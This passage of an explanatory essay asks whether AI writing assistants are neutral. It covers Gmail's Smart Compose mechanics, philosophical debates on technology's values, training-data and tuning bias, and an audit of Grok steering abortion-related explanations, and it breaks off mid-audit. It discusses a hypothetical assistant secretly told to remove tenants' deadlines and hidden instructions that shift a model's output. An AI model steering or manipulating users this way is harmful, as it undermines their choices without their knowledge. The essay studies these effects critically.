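# Are AI writing assistants neutral tools, or do they shape what people write and choose?

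## What is an AI writing assistant, and what would make one neutral?

An AI writing assistant is software that uses a language model to suggest, complete, draft or rewrite text for a writer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Google, Microsoft and other companies now build such assistants into email services and word processors, and many people also use general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with their drafts.

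An AI writing assistant can supply whole sentences, along with their tone and sometimes their argument, whereas older aids such as spelling checkers correct words the writer has already chosen. Because of this, people disagree about whether the assistant is neutral. Some regard it as a tool like any other, with effects that depend on the user. Others think it pushes writers in directions that come from its training data, its design and its maker's business. The two sides often mean different things by "neutral".

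### Four forms of assistance

An inline suggestion is text proposed at the cursor, which the writer accepts with a key press or ignores by typing on. In Gmail's Smart Compose, for example, someone types "I look forward" and the rest of the phrase appears in grey. According to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people compose with such a tool, inline suggestions are the most common way AI text enters people's writing today.

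A reply suggestion is a ready-made answer to a message the user has received. For example, if a colleague asks whether Thursday works, Gmail's Suggested Replies feature can offer an acceptance at the bottom of the thread.

A rewrite is a new version of the user's own draft. Gmail's "Help me write" tool has buttons such as Formalize, Elaborate, Shorten and Polish that can rewrite an email the user has already written, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail making Help Me Write, AI summaries, & Suggested Replies free* (2026).

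In drafting by chat, the user describes the text and the assistant writes it. For example, a parent asks ChatGPT for a note to the school about an absence on Friday, reads the result and asks for a shorter one. Drafting and rewriting are becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026, Google added follow-up instructions to Gmail, which let users say in their own words what the assistant should change in a draft, and undo the change (Google, 2026).

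Inline and reply suggestions appear without the writer asking for them, often before she has decided what to say. A writer who requests a rewrite or a chat draft has at least decided what she wants.

### How many people use them

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026. In July 2024, 34.1% of consumer requests were for help with writing, but by September 2026 that share was down to 21.4%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on spreadsheets that OpenAI released in October. This category covers editing, personal messages, translation, summaries and fiction. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, is now the largest category at 28.1%.

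The number of writing requests to ChatGPT can grow even as writing falls as a share of its use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports 451 million consumer messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Writing's share of messages fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025. Together, these figures imply a rise from roughly 160 million writing requests a day to roughly 630 million. About two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, rather than for new text. Among work-related messages, writing was the most common use, at about 40%.

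The two series do not match exactly. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI has since raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. Both series exclude company accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably understate business use.

They also leave out everything that happens inside Gmail or Word, where public numbers are scarcer and harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of enterprise users of "Help me write" took the suggestion. That rate covers only people who had already asked for help, and it doesn't show how many users ask or how much they change the text before sending it. The first generation of these tools saved each person little typing. In 2019, Smart Compose saved Gmail's 1.5 billion users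 over a billion characters a week, or roughly one character each.

### From a pause in typing to text on the screen

The model at the centre of an assistant takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every "token", a word or piece of a word). Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and developers then train it to give good responses. The second stage includes preference tuning, which is further training on judgements of which answers are better. Typically, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

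Now suppose that a user of an email program types "Thank you for your" and stops.

The program first has to determine when to request a suggestion. The editor built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) sent a request after the writer paused for 750 milliseconds, and the text appeared about a second and a half after the writer had stopped. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that sends a request at almost every keystroke. Its engineers required nine out of ten responses to arrive within 60 milliseconds, fast enough to seem instantaneous.

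The request includes context. For Smart Compose, this was the words typed so far, the subject line, the previous email in the thread, the date and time, and the user's locale, which lets the model choose between "behavior" and "behaviour". Microsoft says that Copilot, its assistant for Word and other office programs, can add material from files and other content that the user has permission to open, a step it calls grounding.

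Newer assistants add a system prompt, standing instructions that the company gives the model and the user usually does not see. The developer Connell explains in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* that Copilot's system prompt contains the rules for what the model may and may not do. The 2019 version of Smart Compose had no system prompt. It only predicted text, based on Google's training on users' emails.

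The model then produces candidates. Smart Compose extends several possible continuations one word at a time and keeps only the most probable, a method known as beam search. Each finished candidate gets a confidence score, the logarithm of its probability adjusted for length. In the simplest version of that adjustment, for a suggestion of *n* words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a context *c*, the score is

(1/*n*) × [log P(*w*₁ | *c*) + log P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) + … + log P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)]

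Three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a joint probability of about 0.5, but an average of about 0.8 per word. Without the division by *n*, long suggestions would nearly always score lower than short ones. Gmail shows the best candidate only if its score clears a threshold. The engineers derived that threshold from a target for how often suggestions should appear, so that frequency is a product decision.

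A suggestion can clear the threshold and still differ from what the writer had in mind. Chen and colleagues compared their models' suggestions with emails that people had written. The largest model they tested this way matched the next word 85% of the time, but the next five words only 44% of the time. The suggestions that didn't match may still have been good ones.

Copilot's output then passes through filters, including what Microsoft calls responsible AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes an older Gmail system, the forerunner of Suggested Replies, whose model could choose only from a prepared set of responses. Its designers built the set to exclude bad grammar ("your the best!"), undue familiarity ("thanks hon!") and rudeness ("Leave me alone"), however often people write such things. They also marked down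 all-purpose answers and made sure that the few replies shown differed in intent.

The last step is displaying the suggestion. In the 2023 experiment, it appeared letter by letter, with random delays to make it feel like a partner's typing, and the writer pressed Tab to accept it word by word. In the study of decisions, a default is what happens if the user does nothing. Google's July 2026 feature, for instance, is "available by default" to end users whose organisation has switched on the underlying services. Choice architecture, another term from that field, is how someone has arranged and presented the options. Gmail shows one inline suggestion, but it could show four, or none until the writer asks. Each arrangement makes some actions easier than others.

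### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call an assistant neutral, or deny that it is, may have any of these claims in mind:

- The tool has no values of its own, and only its uses can be good or bad. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis, and they disagree about whether it holds for any tool at all.
- Its output favours no side.
- It leaves the user's choice free.
- It serves all users equally well.

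Only the first is a purely philosophical claim. The others are at least partly open to measurement, and each needs some sharpening first.

Whether an assistant favours no side depends on which sides are meant. A company can keep its assistant away from party politics, and Bhat and colleagues note that most autocomplete systems are claimed to avoid overt political content. They add that any assistant must still select which framings, examples or arguments to present, apart from the leanings a model picks up in training.

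"Leaves the choice free" can set a weak or a strong standard. Under the weak standard, the writer can always refuse a suggestion. Practically every assistant meets it, and the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control because they could edit the final text. Under the strong standard, the writer ends up saying what she would have said without help. No useful assistant could always meet it, since people often ask for help because they do not know what to say. The serious disagreement is about cases in between, where the writer could have refused a suggestion but the assistant's design made refusal less likely.

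Equal service is the easiest condition to check, and Google's own pages show that Gmail's writing tools don't meet it. In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google announced that "everyone" could now use "Help me write". But according to its help page, *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, the tool is available in only eight languages, and people with personal accounts and no paid plan can use it only in the United States. Proofread, which suggests changes of tone and style, works only in English and only for subscribers. Quality can also differ between users. The 2019 English Smart Compose model had a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words, and Google replaced rarer words and personal names with placeholders before training, so people with an unusual vocabulary could expect less useful suggestions.

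An assistant can be neutral in one sense but not in another, as an invented example shows. A tenant writes to her landlord: "The heating has been off for three weeks and you have ignored two emails. Fix it by Friday or I will report you to the council." She presses a button marked "Polish" and gets: "I am writing to follow up on the heating, which has been out of order for some time. I would be grateful if you could arrange a repair at your earliest convenience."

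A defender of the value-neutrality thesis would say that the button has no values of its own and is no more biased against tenants than a pen is. A critic would reply that somebody decided that polished writing should be mild, or let the training data determine it.

The assistant has no view on housing and might soften the landlord's letters just as much, so it could be perfectly balanced between landlords and tenants. But it still favors people who receive complaints over people who make them. It removed the deadline, the threat and the mention of the two ignored emails, and each of those omissions helps the recipient.

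She can still undo the change or put the deadline back, so her choice remains free in a weak sense. But the buttons that 9to5Google lists would make her email more formal, longer, shorter or more polished, and none would make it firmer. Since July she has been able to type that request herself, but she has to think of it. The service also doesn't help everyone equally. It may give a tenant who struggles with written English a letter that the landlord takes seriously, while a fluent tenant gains little and ends up with a less forceful letter. Google's list of languages does not include Welsh.

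The softening in this example is invented, but an assistant could plausibly change a text's meaning when asked only to tidy it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly altered the meaning of student essays even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. Those essays were about self-driving cars, so the finding supports the general worry about altered meaning, but not the example's assumption that the changes make a text milder.

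Two people may agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the Polish button is neutral. One may call it neutral because the tenant could have pressed undo, while the other may call it biased because the tenant's deadline disappeared.

### Influencing, steering and manipulating

The words for what an assistant does to a writer are also used loosely. "Influence" is the broadest. Bhat and colleagues describe social influence as something that changes people's thoughts, feelings and actions through their interactions with others. An assistant influences a writer whenever it changes the text or the writer's opinion. This influence can be welcome, as it would have been if the tenant's assistant had prompted her to add the date the heating failed.

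Steering is influence with a consistent direction. An assistant that softens nearly every complaint it rewrites is steering, though a single softened complaint might be chance. Steering can be unintentional, since a bias in the training data can steer writers as effectively as an instruction in the system prompt. A company may not learn of it until outsiders measure it.

Manipulation is a narrower charge, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. It is commonly understood as getting a result by bypassing a person's judgement, for example by hiding something, creating a false impression or exploiting inattention. Suppose the assistant's maker also sold software to landlords and had secretly instructed the model to remove deadlines from tenants' letters when they clicked a button labelled "Polish". A tenant could see exactly the same text as in the innocent case. The difference would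 be the maker's purpose and what the label hid from her, and she could not detect either from the email.

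## Can any tool be neutral?

People who call a writing assistant "just a tool" often rely on the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that only a tool's uses can be good or bad. The usual example is a knife, which can be used to kill an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. The philosopher Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reports that most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis, although it remains common among the public and people who develop technology. Explicit defences are rare, but Heyndels, another philosopher, names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception for his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

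### Pitt's argument that values belong to people

Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools contain values in a non-trivial sense only if someone can identify those values empirically from the tools themselves.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from tools.
3. Therefore tools either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Only people endorse things, so on this definition it is hard to see how a bridge or a program could contain a value. His example is a road bridge whose builder supposedly made it low to keep out buses carrying black passengers. The plans give the bridge's height and the depth of its roadbed, but nothing in them shows that the height was chosen out of prejudice and the depth for engineering reasons.

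People also disagree about what an object stands for. At Virginia Tech, the football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and, to a player, a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium is supposed to contain.

He accepts that engineers make value judgements. Suppose a builder could cast a concrete ceiling more cheaply. How much evidence of safety she wants before trying it depends on how she weighs safety against cost. But all human decisions involve such weighing, so calling the ceiling value-laden for that reason tells us only that people decided how to build it.

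The argument that tools are neutral looks strong when applied to a language model, which is a file of billions of numbers. Nobody could inspect the file and point to the number that represents a preference for mild letters. One tenant may dislike what the "Polish" button does to her complaint, while another may use it because she wants to stay on good terms with her landlord. The developers chose how the button should behave, but designers also make such choices for ordinary tools like kettles.

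Pitt also worries that if machines can have bad values, people can blame machines for their own acts. A manager who sends a cruel dismissal letter could say that the assistant wrote it. Miller replies that calling tools neutral can also help people avoid responsibility, as when arms companies use the neutrality of weapons to disclaim responsibility for what their customers do. A software company could likewise call its writing assistant neutral to disclaim responsibility for its customers' letters.

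People who appeal to the thesis often assume it establishes more than it does. Pitt could accept that the button softens nearly every complaint, that its developers wanted it to, and that landlords benefit. He would insist only that the preference for mildness belongs to the developers. So the thesis doesn't support people who say "it's just a tool" to mean that the assistant has no influence on what people write.

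### Winner's bridges and tomato harvesters

Pitt took his bridge example from a famous opponent, Winner (1980), who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people can settle a question of power by how they design or arrange a device. Winner's example was some 200 low overpasses on Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, the official who built much of modern New York, had supposedly kept them low to block twelve-foot buses and so keep poor and black New Yorkers who relied on them from reaching Jones Beach.

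Scholars still dispute this story. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced Caro's account to two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner. Joerges also reported that American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, apparently with one exception, and that people could reach the beaches by other roads. If so, Moses did not need low bridges to keep the buses away.

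The historian Thomas Campanella later measured 20 bridges on the Southern State Parkway, Moses's road towards the beach, and 20 on three other parkways of the period. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) reproduces the results. Clearances averaged 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others. Campanella concluded that Caro's engineer appeared to be right. The figures show that Moses built unusually low, but not why he did. A twelve-foot bus (about 3.66 metres) was taller than the average clearance on any of the four roads, although an arch leaves more room in the middle.

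Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) still described the anecdote about Moses's bridges as subject to debate. Winner has stood by it. He repeats it in *The whale and the reactor* (2020) and adds that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire a search for other examples.

The closest equivalent in a writing assistant would be a secret line in the system prompt telling the model to remove tenants' deadlines. That line would be better evidence of intent than the height of a bridge. But an assistant can also favour one group without anyone planning it, and other examples in Winner fit that case better.

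One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who had alleged a plot. He made a similar point about buildings and buses that disabled people could not use, which he blamed mostly on neglect.

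Google's engineers likewise did not need to dislike anyone in order to give Smart Compose a vocabulary that suited some writers better than others.

Winner also discussed "inherently political" technologies, which leave little choice about the social arrangements around them. An atom bomb, he argued, requires a strict chain of command under any government. Writing assistants are much more flexible. A company could add a "Firmer" button tomorrow, and a writer with a good enough computer can run a downloadable model with her own instructions. Winner thought that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit have fixed its form. Software can be changed overnight, but users' idea of a normal email may be harder to change.

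Winner's argument shows that a design can favour some people before anyone has used it well or badly. Whether a particular assistant does so is a factual question, and answering it requires a measurement comparable to the count of farms that revealed the harvester's effect.

### Miller's test for values in a design

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He argues that a value can be present in an object even if nobody notices it. For example, bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by never think about the bars. Miller also thinks people can identify values empirically, by asking what a feature is for. Pitt may object that this is reasoning, not observation, but scientific observation needs reasoning too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would have been little more than a report of water drops behaving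 oddly near charged plates.

Miller then proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if:

- it has a value-laden function;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively; and
- those features have no other reasonable justification.

Smart Reply, with its prepared set of polite answers, comes close to passing this test. Keeping correspondence civil is a value-laden function, and civility seems to be the only reason to leave out "Leave me alone." A stored list of sentences is an odd physical feature, but Miller argues that content always needs something physical to carry it and that the two can't be sharply separated.

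The mildness of a "Polish" button is a harder case because it might come from the habits of the people who wrote the training text, not from a component that exists to produce it. Even if the button failed Miller's test, it would not follow that it is neutral, since he offers a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. He mentions an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. The camera doesn't meet his three conditions, yet he thinks its failure may reveal what its makers assumed about their customers. Outsiders could examine the button in a similar way by running complaints and replies through it and comparing what it removes from each.

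Pitt's remaining objection is that values in tools are trivial, because they are only the values of the people who made the decisions. Miller answers that objects last. Moses's bridges stayed low long after American attitudes to segregation had changed, and organisations keep old software because nobody fully understands it any more. This reply is weaker for an assistant that its maker can update every week.

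The scale of a developer's decisions is a better argument against neutrality than the truism that human choices involve values. A writer who decides how blunt to be affects her own letters, while a developer who decides what "Polish" does affects everyone who presses the button, including people who have no idea that anyone made a decision.

### Verbeek on what tools invite

In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) focuses on how a tool changes the relation between a person and the world, more than on what the tool contains. He takes from Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour the idea that objects have "scripts", which encourage some actions and discourage others. A speed bump encourages drivers to slow down, and a plastic cup encourages people to throw it away. Tools can also alter perception. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the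 risk of Down's syndrome, so expectant parents come to see the pregnancy partly in terms of disease and its prevention.

With an inline suggestion, for example, accepting the grey words takes one key press, while writing different ones takes many. The writer also sees only one of the likely continuations. The word "Polish" may lead the tenant to focus on her email's tone, when its most useful feature was the deadline.

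Verbeek distinguishes the influence of physical things from that of signs. A road sign slows drivers through its meaning, while a speed bump slows them because driving over it fast could damage their shock absorbers. A writing assistant has both kinds of influence. Its suggestions can inform or persuade, and because they appear at the cursor, accepting them saves effort whatever they mean. This makes the experiments harder to interpret. If people write more favourably about a policy when the suggestions favour it, the suggestions may have convinced them or may only have saved them some typing.

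Users also influence the outcome. Verbeek notes that the telephone and the typewriter began as aids for people who had difficulty hearing or seeing. Someone learning English might use an assistant's suggestions as a language lesson and accept very few of them.

Miller challenges this approach by pointing out that people experience the same object differently. He carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero. Writers may differ as much in how they experience an assistant's grey suggestions. Pens and keyboards also mediate between writers and readers, so mediation alone doesn't explain what is special about an assistant. Verbeek gives good reason to expect some influence, but not to predict its size or direction.

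### Three sources of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more practical way of looking at the problem in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They then sort biases by origin:

- **Preexisting bias** comes from society or from the designers themselves. If people in the training emails usually called engineers "he", the assistant may suggest "he" as well.
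- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the system or from the way its engineers turned a human matter into a calculation. Smart Compose's restricted vocabulary is a plausible example.
- **Emergent bias** appears in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. A politeness that works well between colleagues may weaken a tenant's complaint.

The softened email could have any of these causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Developers might change the training data in one case and the engineering in another. If the cause is that people now use an office tool for disputes, adding a "Firmer" button might be enough.

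By this definition, a consistent leaning is a bias only if it is also unfair. An assistant that tends to suggest short sentences has a consistent leaning, but few people would call it biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. A critic who calls the polished email biased must also argue that people who complain are entitled to better treatment from the software. The classification helps locate the source of a leaning, but it doesn't establish whether the leaning is unfair.

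### What older writing aids supply

Even if no tool is entirely neutral, an AI writing assistant might be no worse than the aids writers have always used, some of which also supply content.

| Aid | What it can add | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker | Corrections to words already on the page | The writer, with spellings from a dictionary |
| Thesaurus | Alternative words | A compiler's list, from which the writer chooses |
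| Letter template | Whole sentences, including claims | An author who has never seen the writer's case |
| Human editor | Anything, including new arguments | A person who has read the draft |
| AI writing assistant | Anything, including new arguments | A model that generates it from the draft |

Even a spellchecker involves some judgement, because somebody chose the words in its dictionary. A writer may notice that choice when her surname is always underlined in red, but the spellchecker doesn't affect what she claims in a letter about her landlord. A thesaurus goes a little further. If she looks up "careful with money", she may find both "thrifty" and "stingy", which express opposite opinions of the same person. But she has to look the phrase up herself, and she sees the alternatives side by side.

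Letter templates have long supplied claims. A tenants' association might publish one that states the landlord's duty to repair the heating and sets a 14-day deadline. Such a template is openly partisan. The tenant knows who wrote it, and anyone can read all of it and object.

A good human editor can do nearly everything an AI assistant can. He may cut the deadline from the tenant's letter, supply a better argument or tell her that she is wrong. She can ask him why, and she knows whom to blame if he spoils the letter. She may also know that he dislikes confrontation or used to work for a letting agency.

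Earlier writing aids also supplied content and changed meaning. An AI assistant can respond to a particular draft, as an editor does, and reach many writers, as a template does, but it has no named author whose interests the writer could take into account. It can also offer an inline suggestion before the writer has made up her mind, whereas an editor usually waits for a draft.

This matters most when the software proposes the claim itself. Suppose a resident answering a council survey types "The council should" and the assistant offers "invest in more cycle lanes". A pen could not have contributed that. The suggestion is a political proposal that readers can support or oppose, and its leaning is visible on the screen. Pitt's demand that critics point to the value is much easier to meet here than it was with the bridge.

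A defender of the value-neutrality thesis can answer that the words are only text until the resident adopts them, and that she is responsible for the proposal she makes to the council. That is a fair point about responsibility, but if she would otherwise have asked for more buses, the suggestion has still changed what the council hears.

### AI as a normal or a cultural technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep under their control, rather than something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

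Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, but they don't mean that it is neutral. They include entrenched bias, weaker social trust and a polluted information environment among its risks, and they hold that such risks matter more if AI is normal. So they concede that AI has influence on a large scale, but they deny that the technology dictates the outcome, because institutions and users can shape how it spreads. It is a misreading to cite them as showing that an assistant has no effect on its users.

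In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, a suggested sentence is more like a digest of what many people have written than like advice from an intelligent agent.

This comparison implies that writing assistants can have a good deal of influence, perhaps more than the word "tool" suggests. Print and markets changed whole societies without having intentions, and a writing assistant can affect a letter without them too. Print and markets also simplify what they pass on. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, much as a suggestion condenses many letters into one phrase. Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that the main issue is an artificial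 agent with intentions.

### Influence without harm or compulsion

Calling an assistant non-neutral is not by itself a criticism. Miller cites the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who argue that a sea dike embodies the value of safety, and few people who live behind one would object to that. Smart Reply's designers built in a preference for civility, and most of its users were probably glad of it. An assistant is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off, for example if a tenant waits another month for heating because it removed the deadline from her letter. Showing that harm takes evidence of what happened to her, as well as evidence that the software changed her words.

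A tool can influence people without compelling them. Miller points out that some technologies do compel people, as when a wall around a housing complex forces the neighbours to walk around it. An inline suggestion doesn't force the writer to do anything, because the writer can ignore it and keep typing. It is closer to the technologies Verbeek describes, which can "invite specific actions without forcefully exacting them".

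But a suggestion that anyone can refuse may still have a consistent effect on a large group. For example, 1,000 tenants might each intend to set their landlord a deadline, and an assistant might offer all of them a milder ending. If 950 ignore it and 50 accept, landlords receive 50 fewer deadlines, even though any of the 50 could have refused.

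## Where do the leanings in suggested text come from?

An assistant that softens tenants' letters may do so because of its training text, or because of tuning, standing instructions or filters that its developers added later. The rule for choosing the next word can also turn a slight tendency into a constant one. Users can't tell the cause from the suggestion alone. Researchers have been able to separate the causes mainly where a company published material such as its training data or its instructions to the model.

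### The training corpus

A newly trained model continues a sentence roughly as the writers in its training corpus did. If most complaints in the corpus end with "I would be grateful", the model will tend to predict that ending for new complaints. But the corpus doesn't represent everyone's views equally, because someone who posts every day contributes far more to it than someone who never posts, and developers decide which text to filter out.

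Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the politics of such corpora. They chose three models with public training data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew large random samples, left out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the early training text was neutral, mostly because it had nothing to do with politics. In the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. Only OLMo 3 had public data for the later stages as well:

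| Training stage of OLMo 3 | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, mostly web pages | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Second stage, more heavily filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

When the two models labeled news articles that people had already rated, they missed 41% of the left-leaning pieces and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

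Ceron and colleagues then asked the three models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and compared the answers with the positions in the training documents. The correlation averaged 0.88 across eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

A correlation over eight policy areas rests on few data points. The early training corpora were also so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that OLMo's answers would probably match Falcon's training data nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that changing the corpus would change the model. They also do not ask for equal numbers of left and right documents. They think complete neutrality is impossible, since including every opinion would mean including defences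 of Nazism.

### The rule for picking the next words

Suppose 1,000 residents answering a council survey each type "The council should spend more on". In the model's training data, 60% of writers continued this phrase with "roads" and 40% with "buses". The model has learned these proportions exactly and has no other information about the residents.

If the program always shows the most likely continuation, all 1,000 residents see "roads", even though "roads" has only a 60% majority in the corpus. The 400 or so residents who wanted buses get no help saying so. Smart Compose's beam search has this effect on whole phrases.

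The effect grows with length. If a text contains three independent choices, each with a 60% majority, only about 22% of writers (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would take the majority option all three times, but a program that always picks the most likely words would suggest that combination to everyone.

The alternative is sampling, in which the program draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities. About 600 residents would then see "roads" and 400 would see "buses". Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

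P(roads) = 0.6^(1/*T*) / (0.6^(1/*T*) + 0.4^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 60 to 40. At 0.5, the share for "roads" rises to 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At 2, the share falls to 55%.

Many programs also cut off the least likely words. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%. If the corpus had been split between roads (60%), buses (37%) and canals (3%), roads and buses would make up 97%, and no resident would see "canals".

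Sampling makes a suggestion less likely to match what the resident wants. If residents' wishes also divide 60 to 40, suggesting "roads" to everyone matches them 60% of the time, while a random draw matches them only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A team that wants people to accept its suggestions therefore has a reason to show the most likely one, even if nobody on the team cares about roads.

Sampling also doesn't correct for a skewed corpus. If the residents were evenly divided, they would still see "roads" 60% of the time.

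### How preference tuning narrows the range

Preference tuning changes how likely a model is to write one thing rather than another. Suppose an untuned model is equally likely to write a mild complaint or a blunt one, and 60% of the people who compare the two prefer the mild one. A common method gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the gap between two answers' rewards reflects how often people prefer one to the other. Here the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405.

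Developers balance high rewards against a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal outcome of this compromise:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the tuned model would write the mild complaint 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it would write the mild version 98% of the time, about 58 times as often as the blunt one. Real training only approximates the formula, but the example shows how a modest preference among raters can become a nearly uniform tone.

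The same arithmetic applies to anything raters slightly prefer, such as warmth, length or caution. It also makes the choice of raters important, because office workers and tenants' advisers might well disagree about which complaint is better.

Tuning probably didn't create the political leaning in OLMo 3. Ceron and colleagues found that the model's stances leaned the same way before and after tuning. They also found that the later datasets contained less political material, though that material was more one-sided. The study covered only one family of models, and companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the data needed for the same comparison.

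A leaning can also follow from aims that don't look political. In *IssueBench*, a study of slant in writing assistance, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. They suggest that a model may favour same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support same-sex marriage. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

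Developers can also train models to avoid slant. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This training also favours a particular tone, which will suit a civil servant's briefing better than a campaigner's leaflet.

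### System prompts and the audit of Grok

A company can change an assistant's behaviour by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model. Anthropic reports that its own prompt, which includes instructions on political balance, can substantially change Claude's answers.

Much of a system prompt is routine. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of methods for detecting ideological bias, reproduces the system prompt that Elon Musk's company xAI deployed with its model Grok 4. The prompt lists the model's tools, the versions available to different subscribers, and a web page for questions about prices. It also includes the instruction "Trust your own knowledge and values", which could affect answers on almost any subject.

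Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured the effect of single instructions on a model's output. They audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social platform X that uses Grok to give background on other people's posts. The audit shows how much a company's hidden instructions can change what a model produces. Writing assistants rely on such instructions too, but the audit doesn't show what they would suggest, because the feature explains posts and does not write them.

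The researchers selected 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. They put each post into the prompt template that X had published and sent it to Grok five times, with web search on. Every answer contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as favouring abortion, opposing it or neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims were supportive and only 4% were opposed. Tsirtsis and colleagues summarised the difference in a measure they call support bias:

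support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

The estimated difference in how often Grok backed the two kinds of post was 0.24, or 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones, a difference of 0.04.

These figures alone don't show that X's instructions were responsible. The pro-life posts in the sample might simply have made points that were easier to support with background facts. The next step dealt with that problem by keeping the posts the same and changing the prompt. X's template had four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed one at a time:

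1. Include only context that is directly relevant and also surprising, informative, educational or entertaining.
2. Avoid stating the obvious.
3. "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective."
4. Use relevant scientific studies and data, and be critical of sources.

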